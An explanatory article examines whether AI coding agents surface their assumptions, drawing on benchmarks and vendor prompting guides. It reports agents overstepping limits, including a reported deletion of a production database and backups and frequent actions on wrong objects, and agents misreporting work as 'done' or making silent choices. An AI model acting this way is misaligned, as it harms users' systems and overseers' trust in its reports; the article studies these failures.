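# Do AI coding agents state their assumptions when told to?

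## What does it mean for a coding agent to surface an assumption?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a software task. In the loop described in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an outside service, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The surrounding program, called the harness, also supplies the model's tools, its permissions and its system prompt, the instructions that come before anything the user types. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode are harnesses. Developers can add their own rules in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads in every session. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) treats such a rule as configuration and the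 loop that carries it out as part of the harness.

A run produces a trace and a final report. The trace records the model's visible reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. The final report is the message that tells the user what the agent did. Harnesses can also ask the user for approval before each action, but Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of those prompts, so approval is a weak check on the agent's assumptions.

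A coding agent usually takes something for granted, because people rarely write complete requests. A task is underspecified when the request leaves open at least one choice that would change how an acceptable solution behaves. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these gaps by what is unclear (the goal, the context or the constraints) and by whether the information is ambiguous or missing. In one of its tasks, the user wants a file's lines counted but asks only for a suitable summary. In another, the request for a sales report no longer specifies which data source is authoritative. The agent has to fill these gaps, so many users add an instruction such as "state your assumptions explicitly". Whether that instruction works depends first on what counts as an assumption.

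### A definition, and seven lines of Python

The most exact definition comes from Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, which presents a tool that makes a model list its choices alongside its code. Take a prompt *p* and the code *c* that a model wrote in response. A proposition is an implicit assumption of the pair if it meets three conditions:

1. *p* does not state it.
2. *c* behaves as if it were true.
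3. At least one alternative would also satisfy *p* but would produce a meaningfully different *c*.

Two versions are "meaningfully different" if their observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out.

Wu's small example is a request to find two numbers in a list of integers that add up to a given target. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved it in seven lines that settle four questions the request leaves open. The function returns the positions of the two numbers, though a caller might expect the numbers themselves. It stops at the first valid pair, on the assumption that there is only one. If no pair fits, it returns an empty list, though it could have returned Python's "None" or raised an error. It stores the numbers it has already seen in a hash map, a lookup table that uses extra memory to avoid comparing every number with every other.

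The first three clearly satisfy the definition, but the fourth is less obvious. When the list holds exactly one valid pair, the hash map and the slower pairwise comparison find the same pair, so the choice counts only if running time and memory count as observable behaviour. With several valid pairs, the two methods can return different answers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target 5, a single pass with a hash map finds 2 and 3, while a pairwise comparison that starts from the first number finds 1 and 4. A user who read "I used a hash map for speed" in the final report would not learn that the choice also affects which pair the caller gets.

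The definition does not depend on how popular a choice is. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides, describes six agents (five running Anthropic models, one running GPT-5.5) that implemented the same loosely worded rate limiter, a component that lets each client use tokens from a balance that refills over time. The wording did not cover requests with a zero or negative cost, or requests that cost more than the balance can ever hold. All six builds admitted a request with zero cost. Five admitted a cost of minus one, and in four of them this pushed the balance above its cap. Five told the caller when to retry a request that cost too much to ever succeed. The intended behaviour was to reject zero and negative costs, and to mark the oversized request as never worth retrying. Six builds of one component are a tiny sample, but they show that nearly all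 the agents given a task can make the same wrong choice without stating it.

### Six categories, and why the rare ones matter

Wu sorted 676 implicit assumptions from 180 Python tasks into six categories. A task usually contains several assumptions, so the shares of tasks in each category add up to far more than 100 percent.

| Category | What the code settles | Share of tasks | Share of assumptions |
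|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Which inputs are acceptable, and what the caller guarantees | 86% | 30% |
| Error policy | How the code signals failure | 81% | 25% |
| Performance | Algorithm, caching, data structures | 76% | 22% |
| Data format | What the code returns, and in what shape | 75% | 21% |
| Persistence | Where data lives, and whether it lasts | 4% | 1% |
| Security | Authentication, cryptography, access control | 3% | 1% |

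These frequencies reflect the exercises more than software in general. Of the 180 tasks, 150 come from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short programming problems. All 13 persistence and security assumptions come from the other 30, which Wu wrote partly to elicit them. GPT-4o produced the reference list for every task, and two developers checked only the entries for Wu's 30 tasks, rejecting two of 111. The ordering of the common categories is plausible, but the 3 percent doesn't measure the share of real work that involves security.

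The rare categories can still matter most, because their mistakes can go unnoticed. If a function returns positions and the caller wanted values, something tends to break the first time the caller uses the result. Wu's other running example is a login system. A typical implementation hashes passwords with MD5, which is far too weak for the purpose, and keeps sessions in the program's memory, where a restart would erase them. Users can still log in, so neither mistake is obvious. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) gives the example of a payment-cancellation routine that checks only a site identifier and the payment's status. The check makes sense if the identifier is enough to authenticate the user, or if no attacker can set it. Neither assumption is stated in the code, so an auditor has to infer them from what the routine does.

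In the Hindustan Times, Arshad Tanveer, a vice president at the consultancy Bounteous, imagines a business example in which a ticket asks for a fee-reversal feature that works like the old one, whose product owner has left. The agent can build the feature, update the ledger and write tests, but still omit the supervisor's approval and the audit record because neither is in the ticket. An assumption like this is material, meaning that the user would reject the result if it were wrong. How often an assumption comes up is a poor guide to whether it is material.

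### Gaps, beliefs, decisions and false premises

People use "assumption" for at least four things, and the instruction to state assumptions suits some better than others. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a nightly data export and says that the database query is the slow part.

Only the user, or whoever reads the export, can say whether the order of the rows may change, so this is a gap in the user's intent. Such gaps can lead to serious damage. Ji and colleagues describe the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups when its job was in a staging environment (a copy for testing). In their own experiments on 69 kinds of operations task, with approval prompts switched off, agents acted on the wrong object or did more than the job required in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination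 of model and harness.

An agent that guesses whether any other script calls the function it is about to rewrite is relying on an unchecked belief, which it should resolve by looking in the repository. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, classes a gap as benign when the agent can fill it by exploring its environment. Such guesses can be wrong. In an example from *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), a model made assumptions about program behaviour beyond the snippets it was shown and wrongly concluded that two programs were equivalent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "done" when the text in its context supported that claim but the repository did not.

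Errors of this sort also compound. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the odds that an agent fails a request roughly double with each unverified mistake in the code it is building on. Part of that increase arises because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, but agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' own code. An agent that assumes nothing else calls a function is honest to say so, but it would do better to search the code for callers.

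Choosing between running the export in parallel and caching part of it is a design decision. The user may have no preference, or may form one only after hearing the consequences of each option. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents select frameworks and set up infrastructure in seconds, and that almost nobody reviews these choices as the architectural decisions they are. Design decisions can be hard to separate from intent, as the hash map example showed. Wu's definition covers both, provided the alternatives would behave differently.

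The user's remark about the query is a false premise if the slow part is really the file compression. It fails Wu's first condition because the request states it. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) defines a premise as any background information the user gives in the prompt, and treats valid code as following only from correct premises. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests this situation by giving agents a plausible but wrong diagnosis of a real bug. In one case, the agent accepted the diagnosis and applied a redundant, incorrect fix, even though the code it had seen contradicted the diagnosis. The user needs the agent to object to the false premise. An agent that reports "I assumed the query was the slow part, as you said" follows the instruction literally without helping the user.

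### Ask, flag or stay silent

An agent that intends to do the task has three options when it finds a gap that only the user can fill. It can ask a clarifying question before choosing. It can proceed and flag the assumption by telling the user, in text they will see, that it made this particular choice and that they can change it. Or it can make a silent commitment, which means proceeding without telling the user about the choice.

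*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia et al., 2024) illustrates the first two with a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris. She means the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but the system gives her the flight time between the European cities. It could have asked which cities and means of transport she meant, or it could have stated its assumptions with the answer, so that she would have seen at once what to correct.

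A question interrupts the user, and *LHAW* proposes that an agent should ask only when the information is worth more than the interruption. A flag takes some time to read, but it often arrives after the work is done. The delay hardly matters for a function that someone can rewrite in a minute, but it makes the flag useless if the agent has deleted a database.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' behaviour into nearly the same options, labelled Ask, Assume and Unaware. It covers deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, so its results may not carry over to code. Unaware was the most common category for all three agents, and when they did recognise a gap, they mostly stated an assumption and went on. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers that showed no recognition of a gap.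 Wen and colleagues suspect that agents recognise the gap mainly when it is large. If so, the result doesn't count against stating assumptions, though a stated assumption doesn't fix anything until a user acts on it.

To flag an assumption, an agent has to notice that there is a choice, judge that the choice matters, and report it. A run can fail at any of these steps. "Notice" here means only that an alternative appears somewhere in the run, and doesn't imply awareness.

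Assumptions are probably hardest for an agent to notice when they follow a strong convention. When all six builds admit a request that costs nothing, the alternative may never have come up in any of them. But noticing an alternative isn't enough. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash that considered the correct option, which was to apply new data only to the fields that had failed. Before writing any code, it chose another option to preserve an existing error. The task never asked for that, so this preference was the agent's implicit assumption, and it was visible in the trace. The resulting patch failed two of 69 tests.

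An agent has to judge which assumptions to report because there are so many. Wu's tasks average 3.8 assumptions in about 11 lines of code. At that density, a 300-line change would contain around a hundred, though short standalone functions may well be denser than ordinary code. If the final report listed them all, the user would struggle to find the few that matter to them. False flags (assumptions that the request had already settled, or that the code doesn't make) would make this harder.

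Wen and colleagues classified runs by the agent's reasoning as well as its answer, so an assumption that appeared only in the reasoning could count as stated. A user who reads only the final report would not see that assumption.

### Why a passing test doesn't help

Developers mostly judge agents' code by running tests, which check whether the code does what it should, not what the agent says in its final report. If two agents submit the same patch, they get the same score, even if one flags its three riskiest choices and the other says only that the task is complete.

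Passing the tests also doesn't show that the agent chose well where the request left details open. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two common benchmarks of software tasks in real repositories, for tests that require details the task never mentions. In one task from the web framework Django, the agent must stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an extremely large year. The hidden test accepts only the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

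Two language models used as judges found tests of this kind in 23 percent of the Verified tasks and 35 percent of the public Pro tasks. They wrongly flagged 4 percent of tasks known to be sound. The 30 best submissions to Verified solved on average 31 percent of the tasks with such tests and 88 percent of the others. After Aggarwal and Hu had the tests loosened, 61 percent of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. An agent that fails one of these tasks has therefore often made a reasonable choice that differs from the original developer's, while an agent that passes has guessed the developer's choice. In both cases, the agent may not have told the user that it made a choice.

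Tests don't catch other choices at all. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes with a patch that fixes the bug but breaks a rule a reviewer would enforce. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found almost no association between test results and compliance with a project's design constraints (Cramér's V was at most 0.11, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Some of the violated constraints concerned security checks.

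Huang and colleagues, who tested five models in four harnesses, come closest to isolating the effect of an unstated rule. When they made a task's constraints ambiguous or left them out, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. The drop in compliance measures how much can go wrong while the task still counts as complete. It doesn't measure disobedience, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody gave it.

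## What are coding agents told to do about assumptions?

On 26 January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted notes on a few weeks of heavy programming with Claude Code. In a passage quoted in a Hacker News thread (bigwheels, 2026), he wrote that the agents' mistakes were no longer simple syntax errors. Most often, the models made wrong assumptions about what the user wanted and carried on "without checking". They also didn't seek clarification, point out inconsistencies or present tradeoffs. He said things improved in plan mode, where the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything, but the problems persisted "despite a few simple attempts to fix it via instructions" in CLAUDE.md.

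That last remark is weak evidence that the instruction doesn't work. Karpathy didn't give the wording of his instructions. His complaint also covered bloated code and deleted comments, so some of his attempts may have had nothing to do with assumptions.

### The CLAUDE.md that followed

A day later, a developer with the GitHub account forrestchang published a CLAUDE.md based on Karpathy's complaints. Agentpedia (2026), a guide site for coding agents, counted 226,645 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) for the project on 30 October 2026. Neither Karpathy nor Anthropic has endorsed the 65-line file, and its developer has published no test results, so the stars only show that many people want something like it.

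The first of the file's four rules tells the agent how to handle assumptions before it implements anything. In Moltchat Agent Commons' copy, *Andrej Karpathy coding guidelines (CLAUDE.md)* (2026), the rule begins, "State your assumptions explicitly. If uncertain, ask." If a request has several interpretations, the agent should present them and not "pick silently". If something is unclear, it should stop, name what is confusing and ask. According to a note at the top of the file, the rules favour caution over speed, and the agent can use its judgment on trivial tasks.

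Under the rule, the agent should state every assumption but ask only when it is uncertain. An agent that has considered only one reading of a request won't be uncertain, so it won't ask, and it may not recognise that reading as an assumption. The file also doesn't specify where to state assumptions, so an agent could arguably comply by putting them in its reasoning, where many users would never look.

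The project's own example shows an agent asking questions, not stating assumptions. A user wants a feature to export user data. In the bad version, which Agentpedia reproduces, the agent silently exports all users and chooses the fields itself. In the good version, it writes no code but asks about the scope, delivery format, fields and volume of data, then suggests the simplest approach. The file's closing list of signs that the rules are working includes smaller changes, fewer rewrites and questions asked before coding, but not stated assumptions.

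Another line in the file could even lead the agent to make more unstated assumptions. It forbids error handling for "impossible scenarios", so the agent has to decide what can't happen. That decision is often an assumption about what callers guarantee, which belongs to the largest category in Wu's classification.

### Four forms of the instruction

Most instructions that users and vendors give coding agents about assumptions take one of four forms. The forms differ mainly in when the agent has to notice that it is making a choice.

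| Form | When the agent has to notice the choice | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before starting | Before the first edit | Make the choice themselves |
| State assumptions before coding | Before the first edit | Interrupt, if they are watching |
| Log decisions while working | When it makes the choice | Read the log during or after the run |
| List assumptions in the final report | By the end of the run | Request a change, if the action is reversible |

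UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, another set of teaching slides, illustrates the differences with a sample request. A command-line search tool crashes when the query is empty, and the user writes, "Make them print no results and return 0." This could mean printing the words "no results" or printing nothing. A person at a terminal would hardly care, but a script that reads the tool's output might treat the words as a search result.

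To ask about this before starting, the agent has to notice the double meaning from the request and whatever it has read in the repository. OpenAI recommends Codex's Plan mode for ambiguous tasks because it lets the agent gather context and ask questions before it implements anything. Users can also ask Codex to interview them about a rough idea. The UT Austin request is narrower and ends with "Ask before changing the CLI contract", where the contract is the behaviour that users and other programs rely on. The agent then doesn't have to judge which choices matter in general, but it still has to recognise that choosing between two words and no output may affect that contract.

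Stating the assumption first takes the same foresight, but the agent then picks a reading and continues, so the statement can't prevent a wrong choice if the user is away. Neither form covers a choice that comes up only during the work. For example, the agent may discover halfway through that a query made up of spaces takes a different path through the code, and then have to decide whether that query counts as empty.

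An agent can also be told to log its choices as it works. Thariq Shihipar, a developer at Anthropic, has Claude Code record its decisions in a temporary file called implementation-notes.md, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic developer shares prompting tips for Fable 5*. When the agent meets an unexpected edge case, it should take the conservative option, log the deviation and keep working. Shihipar uses the notes in a summary for colleagues. He also has Claude write a report on the changes with a quiz at the end, and he merges the code only after answering every question correctly. Few users are likely to be that thorough, and those who don't read the log know no more about the agent's choices than if it hadn't recorded them.

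The fourth form appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for the company's 2025 model. Under one of its sample prompts, meant for developers who want fewer interruptions, the agent must not ask the human to confirm assumptions. It must choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and "document it for the user's reference after you finish acting". The agent may have made the assumption hundreds of steps before it finishes, and would then have to recover it from the trace or the finished code.

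The sample prompt's stated reason is that the agent "can always adjust later". An agent can adjust after using the search tool, but not after deleting a production database. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI recommends that agents ask much more readily before deleting a file or making a payment than before running a search.

Some instructions don't specify when the agent should state its assumptions. UT Austin's slides suggest a standing rule to "State assumptions and uncertainty instead of guessing", and to object when the agent disagrees with how the user has framed the request. Objecting helps catch false premises, which a list of assumptions tends to miss. But an agent could state its assumptions before, during or after the work, so a user checking compliance would have to decide which of these counts.

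### What the vendors recommend

OpenAI's general policy is that its models should state their assumptions by default. The policy is part of the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The default behaviours in the first version, listed in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included asking clarifying questions when necessary but not stating assumptions. A later version added the heading "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists that heading as guideline-level, which means other instructions can override it.

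OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) also covers agents that act on a user's behalf. It gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid this, the model should work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask where appropriate. This is close to the idea of a material assumption, applied before the agent acts.

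OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* gives people who build coding agents a starter prompt written for GPT-5.3-Codex. The prompt tells the agent to fill in missing details with "reasonable assumptions" and finish a working version, and not to end its turn with requests for clarification "unless truly blocked". Unlike the GPT-5 sample prompt, it doesn't tell the agent to document those assumptions after a code change. It mentions listing assumptions only for code reviews. After a code change, the final message should explain what changed, where and why. An agent could include its assumptions when explaining why, but it could also leave them out and still follow the prompt.

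OpenAI tuned the starter prompt partly for "bias for action" on its internal evaluations, and acknowledges in the guide that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. This matters because many developers copy such prompts into products where a person is available to answer. However, an undated Codex CLI system prompt reposted by elifuzz does call for "clearly stating assumptions", right after calling for a concise tone.

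The newest guidance, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. OpenAI presents this as better collaboration, but warns that the model can stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. The guide therefore offers prompts that encourage it to act more autonomously. One tells the agent to complete all the work it is already authorised to do before asking a clarifying question, so that the user can approve "a concrete, reviewable result". This makes sense for a reversible edit, but the user then decides whether to keep what the agent has built instead of deciding what to build, and may find it easier to accept the result than to reconsider the choice.

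Shihipar's advice is one Anthropic developer's practice and shouldn't be read as company policy. He puts more of the burden on the user, arguing that the quality of results from Anthropic's Fable 5 depends on how well users can clarify what they don't know. If they are too vague, the agent falls back on industry defaults that may not fit, and if they are too specific, it may follow the instructions rigidly when it should change course. He suggests asking for a "blindspot pass" before work begins, in which Claude looks for things the user hasn't considered. He also has Claude interview him, starting with the questions whose answers would change the architecture. Once work is under way, however, his rule is to log and continue, which is close to OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.

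### When the instructions conflict

A rule to state assumptions usually reaches the agent alongside other rules. Suppose a developer uses OpenAI's Codex starter prompt, copies the line from the Karpathy-inspired file into AGENTS.md and asks for the search fix without UT Austin's closing instruction to ask. The combined prompt would include these lines:

- **Starter prompt:** "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked"
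- **Starter prompt:** "Default: be very concise"
- **AGENTS.md:** "State your assumptions explicitly. If uncertain, ask."
- **Request:** "Empty searches crash. Make them print no results and return 0."

AGENTS.md and the starter prompt conflict when the agent is unsure what "print no results" means. AGENTS.md requires the agent to ask, but the starter prompt allows questions only when the agent is blocked, and an agent that can implement either reading isn't blocked.

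Stating the assumption is easier to reconcile with the other instructions. The agent could print the words "no results" and add one sentence to its final report: "I took 'print no results' to mean printing those words; tell me if you want no output." That is concise and doesn't interrupt the user, but it comes after the code, and the instruction in AGENTS.md is to state assumptions before coding. Stating it earlier is awkward because, under the starter prompt, the agent shouldn't message the user mid-turn about its plan, and an assumption about what to build is arguably part of the plan. Brevity is an obstacle only when there are too many assumptions to list in a short report.

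Vendors have observed a conflict between asking questions and working autonomously, but they have not published figures on it. OpenAI reports that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) can make GPT-6 Astra pause and block work early. The Karpathy-inspired file is also available as a skill, and its line about stopping when something is unclear could plausibly have this effect. OpenAI's remedy is to state which instructions take priority and to have the agent quote the line that made it pause. According to the GPT-5 guide, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that the model's occasional requests for clarification created unnecessary friction in longer tasks, and it wrote a prompt telling the agent to "almost never" ask whether to proceed with a plan.

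In its Codex guide, OpenAI advises developers to remove instructions to announce a plan or give status updates, because these can make the model stop before it has finished. OpenAI doesn't mention assumptions in this advice, but listing them before the first edit is similar to announcing a plan. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.3-Codex and later models as better at sending messages during a run, so the warning may matter less for them.

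The evidence on whether brevity leads agents to omit assumptions is indirect. OpenAI warned that GPT-5.1 could be so concise that its answers were incomplete. Cursor found GPT-5's status updates and closing summaries disruptive and set the model's verbosity to low. Both observations concern message length in general. Assumptions are plausibly among the first things an agent cuts when it shortens its report, but neither company reports checking this.

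A sample prompt in the GPT-6 guide might suppress flags more directly. It forbids "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers" and similar additions prompted by hypothetical risks. This doesn't contradict a user's request for assumptions, because a flag the user asked for isn't unsolicited. Without that request, a sentence such as "I assumed that no other script reads this output" looks a lot like a disclaimer, though it's an open question whether agents treat it as one.

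Conflicting instructions may also do harm beyond causing an agent to break one of them. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 guide that contradictory instructions can hurt that model's performance more than other models', because it spends reasoning on reconciling them. The guide's example is a clinic's scheduling assistant told both to get the patient's consent before booking and to book urgent cases without contacting the patient. A coding agent told both to ask questions and not to ask them faces a similar conflict. Its developer can avoid the conflict by specifying which choices the agent should ask about and where it should report the others, though agents don't reliably follow even clear rules in an instruction file.

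## How often do agents flag assumptions when nobody asks them to?

Agents almost never flag assumptions unprompted, according to the most direct evidence available. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents data-science tasks with one important detail missing, then checked whether each final answer presented the agent's choice as something the user could change. No model did so in more than 4 percent of its runs. None of the prompts told the agents to state their assumptions, so the result is a baseline for judging such an instruction and doesn't show that agents would disobey one.

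### Two columns and no way to choose between them

*Ambig-DS* contains 112 pairs of tasks. One version in each pair is a complete task from an existing benchmark, and Stoisser and colleagues made the other by removing one piece of information. In 51 pairs they removed the target, which is the column the agent should train a model to predict. In the other 61 they removed the metric that will score the predictions. The same program scores both versions, so their scores are comparable.

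In one task, the agent has to forecast hourly demand for rental bikes. The complete prompt names the target column, "count". In the ambiguous version, that column is renamed "val_1", a decoy column called "val_2" is added, and the prompt mentions only a "value" to predict. The decoy contains the same values as the real target, assigned to different rows, and in most tasks it is about as easy to predict from the other columns as the target is. When prompted to work out which column was real, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right 56.9 percent of the time over 51 tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

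The files don't contain the information an agent needs to resolve this gap. Gemini 3 Flash inferred that the two columns were counts of casual and registered riders, which the original data did contain, and trained a model to predict their sum. This reading was plausible, but nothing in the files supported it. The submission was valid but scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 on the complete version. When the agent could ask one question, it learned which column to use and scored 0.937 again.

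A missing metric causes a different kind of mistake. In another task, the agent predicts which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. The complete prompt describes the metric, which scores how well the predicted probabilities rank successful requests above unsuccessful ones. Without that description, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones, which discards most of the ranking, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340.

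Stoisser and colleagues ran the three models above, plus GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, in OpenCode. In the baseline condition, nobody invited the agents to ask questions, but they could still flag the problem or decline to choose. On the ambiguous target tasks, they submitted valid predictions for the wrong target in between 39 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 63 percent (GPT-5.4) of runs.

These wrong-target rates mainly show that the agents guessed, since a blind choice between two columns would be wrong about half the time. Most of the runs that hit the intended column were guesses too. An agent that guessed and told the user would get the same wrong-target rate as one that guessed silently.

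On the metric tasks, agents optimised for the wrong objective in 5 to 18 percent of runs. In another 8 to 49 percent of runs, they submitted a placeholder, such as a copied baseline or the same prediction for every row. Stoisser and colleagues count both as silent failures under ambiguity. But for four of the five models, placeholders were just about as common when the agent could ask for the metric, so the ambiguity probably didn't cause most of them.

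### What the trace mentions and the final answer leaves out

An agent that never notices a gap needs different help from one that notices it and doesn't tell the user. To separate the two, Stoisser and colleagues had a language model label the trace and the final answer of each baseline run. A trace could name the gap explicitly (for example, "no target column is specified"), hint at it, or carry on as if the task were clear. A final answer could flag the choice as one the user could override, name the choice without inviting a correction, or not mention it. These are the results for the target tasks:

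| Model | Trace names the gap | Trace hints at it | Trace doesn't mention it | Answer flags the choice | Answer only names it | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 11% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 12% | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 41% | 4% | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 54% | 0% | 12% | 88% |

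GPT-5.4 was the only agent to flag its choice in any of its answers, and its 4 percent rate amounts to about two runs. Gemini 3 Flash never flagged its choice, although it acknowledged the gap in some form in 89 percent of its traces. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no sign of noticing the gap in more than half of its traces, and almost never named it outright. An instruction to state assumptions might therefore help Gemini more than Claude, because Gemini usually noticed the gap.

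The near-zero rates depend on a strict test, under which naming a choice does not count as flagging it. 12 to 75 percent of answers at least named the choice, as in "I trained the model to predict val_1." A user who knows that val_2 was the right column would catch the mistake from that sentence, but one who doesn't know there were two candidates would read it as a routine description of the work.

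On the metric tasks, the agents disclosed even less. Four of the models never mentioned the missing metric in their traces, and Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it in 9 percent. No final answer flagged the choice of metric, and only GPT-5.4 ever named the metric it chose, in 18 percent of runs. One likely reason is that an agent can't start training without picking a column, but it can pick a familiar metric by habit without anything stopping it. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that the agents didn't recognise that the metric was missing. That is probably right, although a trace contains only the reasoning that a model makes visible.

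The prompt may have lowered the flag rate. For the target tasks, it told the agent to act as a data scientist, said where the files were, and required the agent to run the code itself and save its predictions. It didn't ask for a final message or suggest that anyone would read one. An agent might flag more assumptions when a colleague is waiting for an explanation. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the reliability checks that Stoisser and colleagues report cover their classification of the metric runs, not this audit.

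### One question, offered in two ways

In a third condition, the agent could explore the data but not train anything, and then had to write either one question of up to 50 words or the word "NONE". Another language model answered truthfully, but only what the agent had literally asked. Wrong-target submissions fell to between 2 and 24 percent. On the target tasks, the answers recovered roughly 60 to 90 percent of the score lost to ambiguity, depending on the model. On the metric tasks, they recovered nearly all of it for most models. The ambiguous target tasks also hid the other columns' names, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

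So the agents could use the missing information once they had it. Stoisser and colleagues treat the recovery as an upper bound, since real users can be vague, mistaken or unavailable. Agents also had to ask about the right gap. When allowed one question, GPT-5.4 Nano asked something on every ambiguous target task but still chose the wrong target in 18 percent of runs.

They then compared two prompts that let the agent ask a question. The permissive prompt said that the agent could ask one question or write "NONE". The conservative prompt added that it should ask only if the prompt and data couldn't answer the question, and that unnecessary questions would carry a penalty. Each cell below gives the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked a question, then the share of complete tasks on which it did.

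| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |

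With the permissive prompt, most agents asked questions even when they didn't need to. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on every task. On the complete tasks, the questions were mostly about taste, information already in the prompt, or modelling advice that the answering model had to refuse to give. The conservative prompt removed nearly all of these questions, but also many useful ones. GPT-5.4 went from asking about every missing metric to asking about none.

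Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably detect when to ask, whatever the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly an exception. With the conservative prompt, it asked on 94 percent of the ambiguous target tasks and 70 percent of the ambiguous metric tasks, and never on a complete task. The other four models either asked too often or failed to ask about most of the missing metrics.

A few sentences in the prompt could therefore move the same model from one extreme to the other. The near-absence of flags in the baseline is thus weak evidence of what an instruction to flag would achieve, and only experiments that add such an instruction can show its effect. But the permissive prompt made agents ask more questions without making them much better at telling which tasks had a gap, and a request for assumptions could have the same effect on flags.

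### When the guess changes something

Wrong guesses can do more damage in the operations tasks of Ji and colleagues' benchmark, UnderspecBench, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Ji and colleagues wrote each of the 69 tasks in 32 ways, which gives 2,208 prompts. For each task, the environment and the correct action stayed the same, but the wording varied in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. In the vaguest prompts, a phrase such as "the old one" matched several objects.

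They tested five combinations of model and harness, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. A program compared the system before and after each run, so no language model had to judge whether the agent had touched the wrong thing. The overstepping rates of 55.8 to 67.8 percent mentioned earlier cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rates were 27.0 to 46.3 percent.

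Vagueness about which object to act on did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that affected a wrong object rose from 9.6 percent when the prompt identified the object uniquely to 75.1 percent with the vaguest references. The share in which the agent did more than the task required rose from 31.4 to 87.0 percent, so agents often overreached even when the object was named precisely.

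The potential damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the wording placed the operation on a contained system, and in 64.0 percent when it was on a shared or production system. Refusals rose from 0.5 to 1.0 percent. The wording only indicated where the operation would take place, so an explicit warning to be careful might work better.

Still, the finding has some support from tasks outside software development. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of general tasks, such as handling email and booking travel. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and stop on the other, by refusing or asking. Agents stopped correctly on 58.5 percent of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8 percent of those that only called for information. If agents don't become more cautious when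 an action has consequences, they may not pick out the riskiest assumptions for their final reports either, though neither benchmark tested that.

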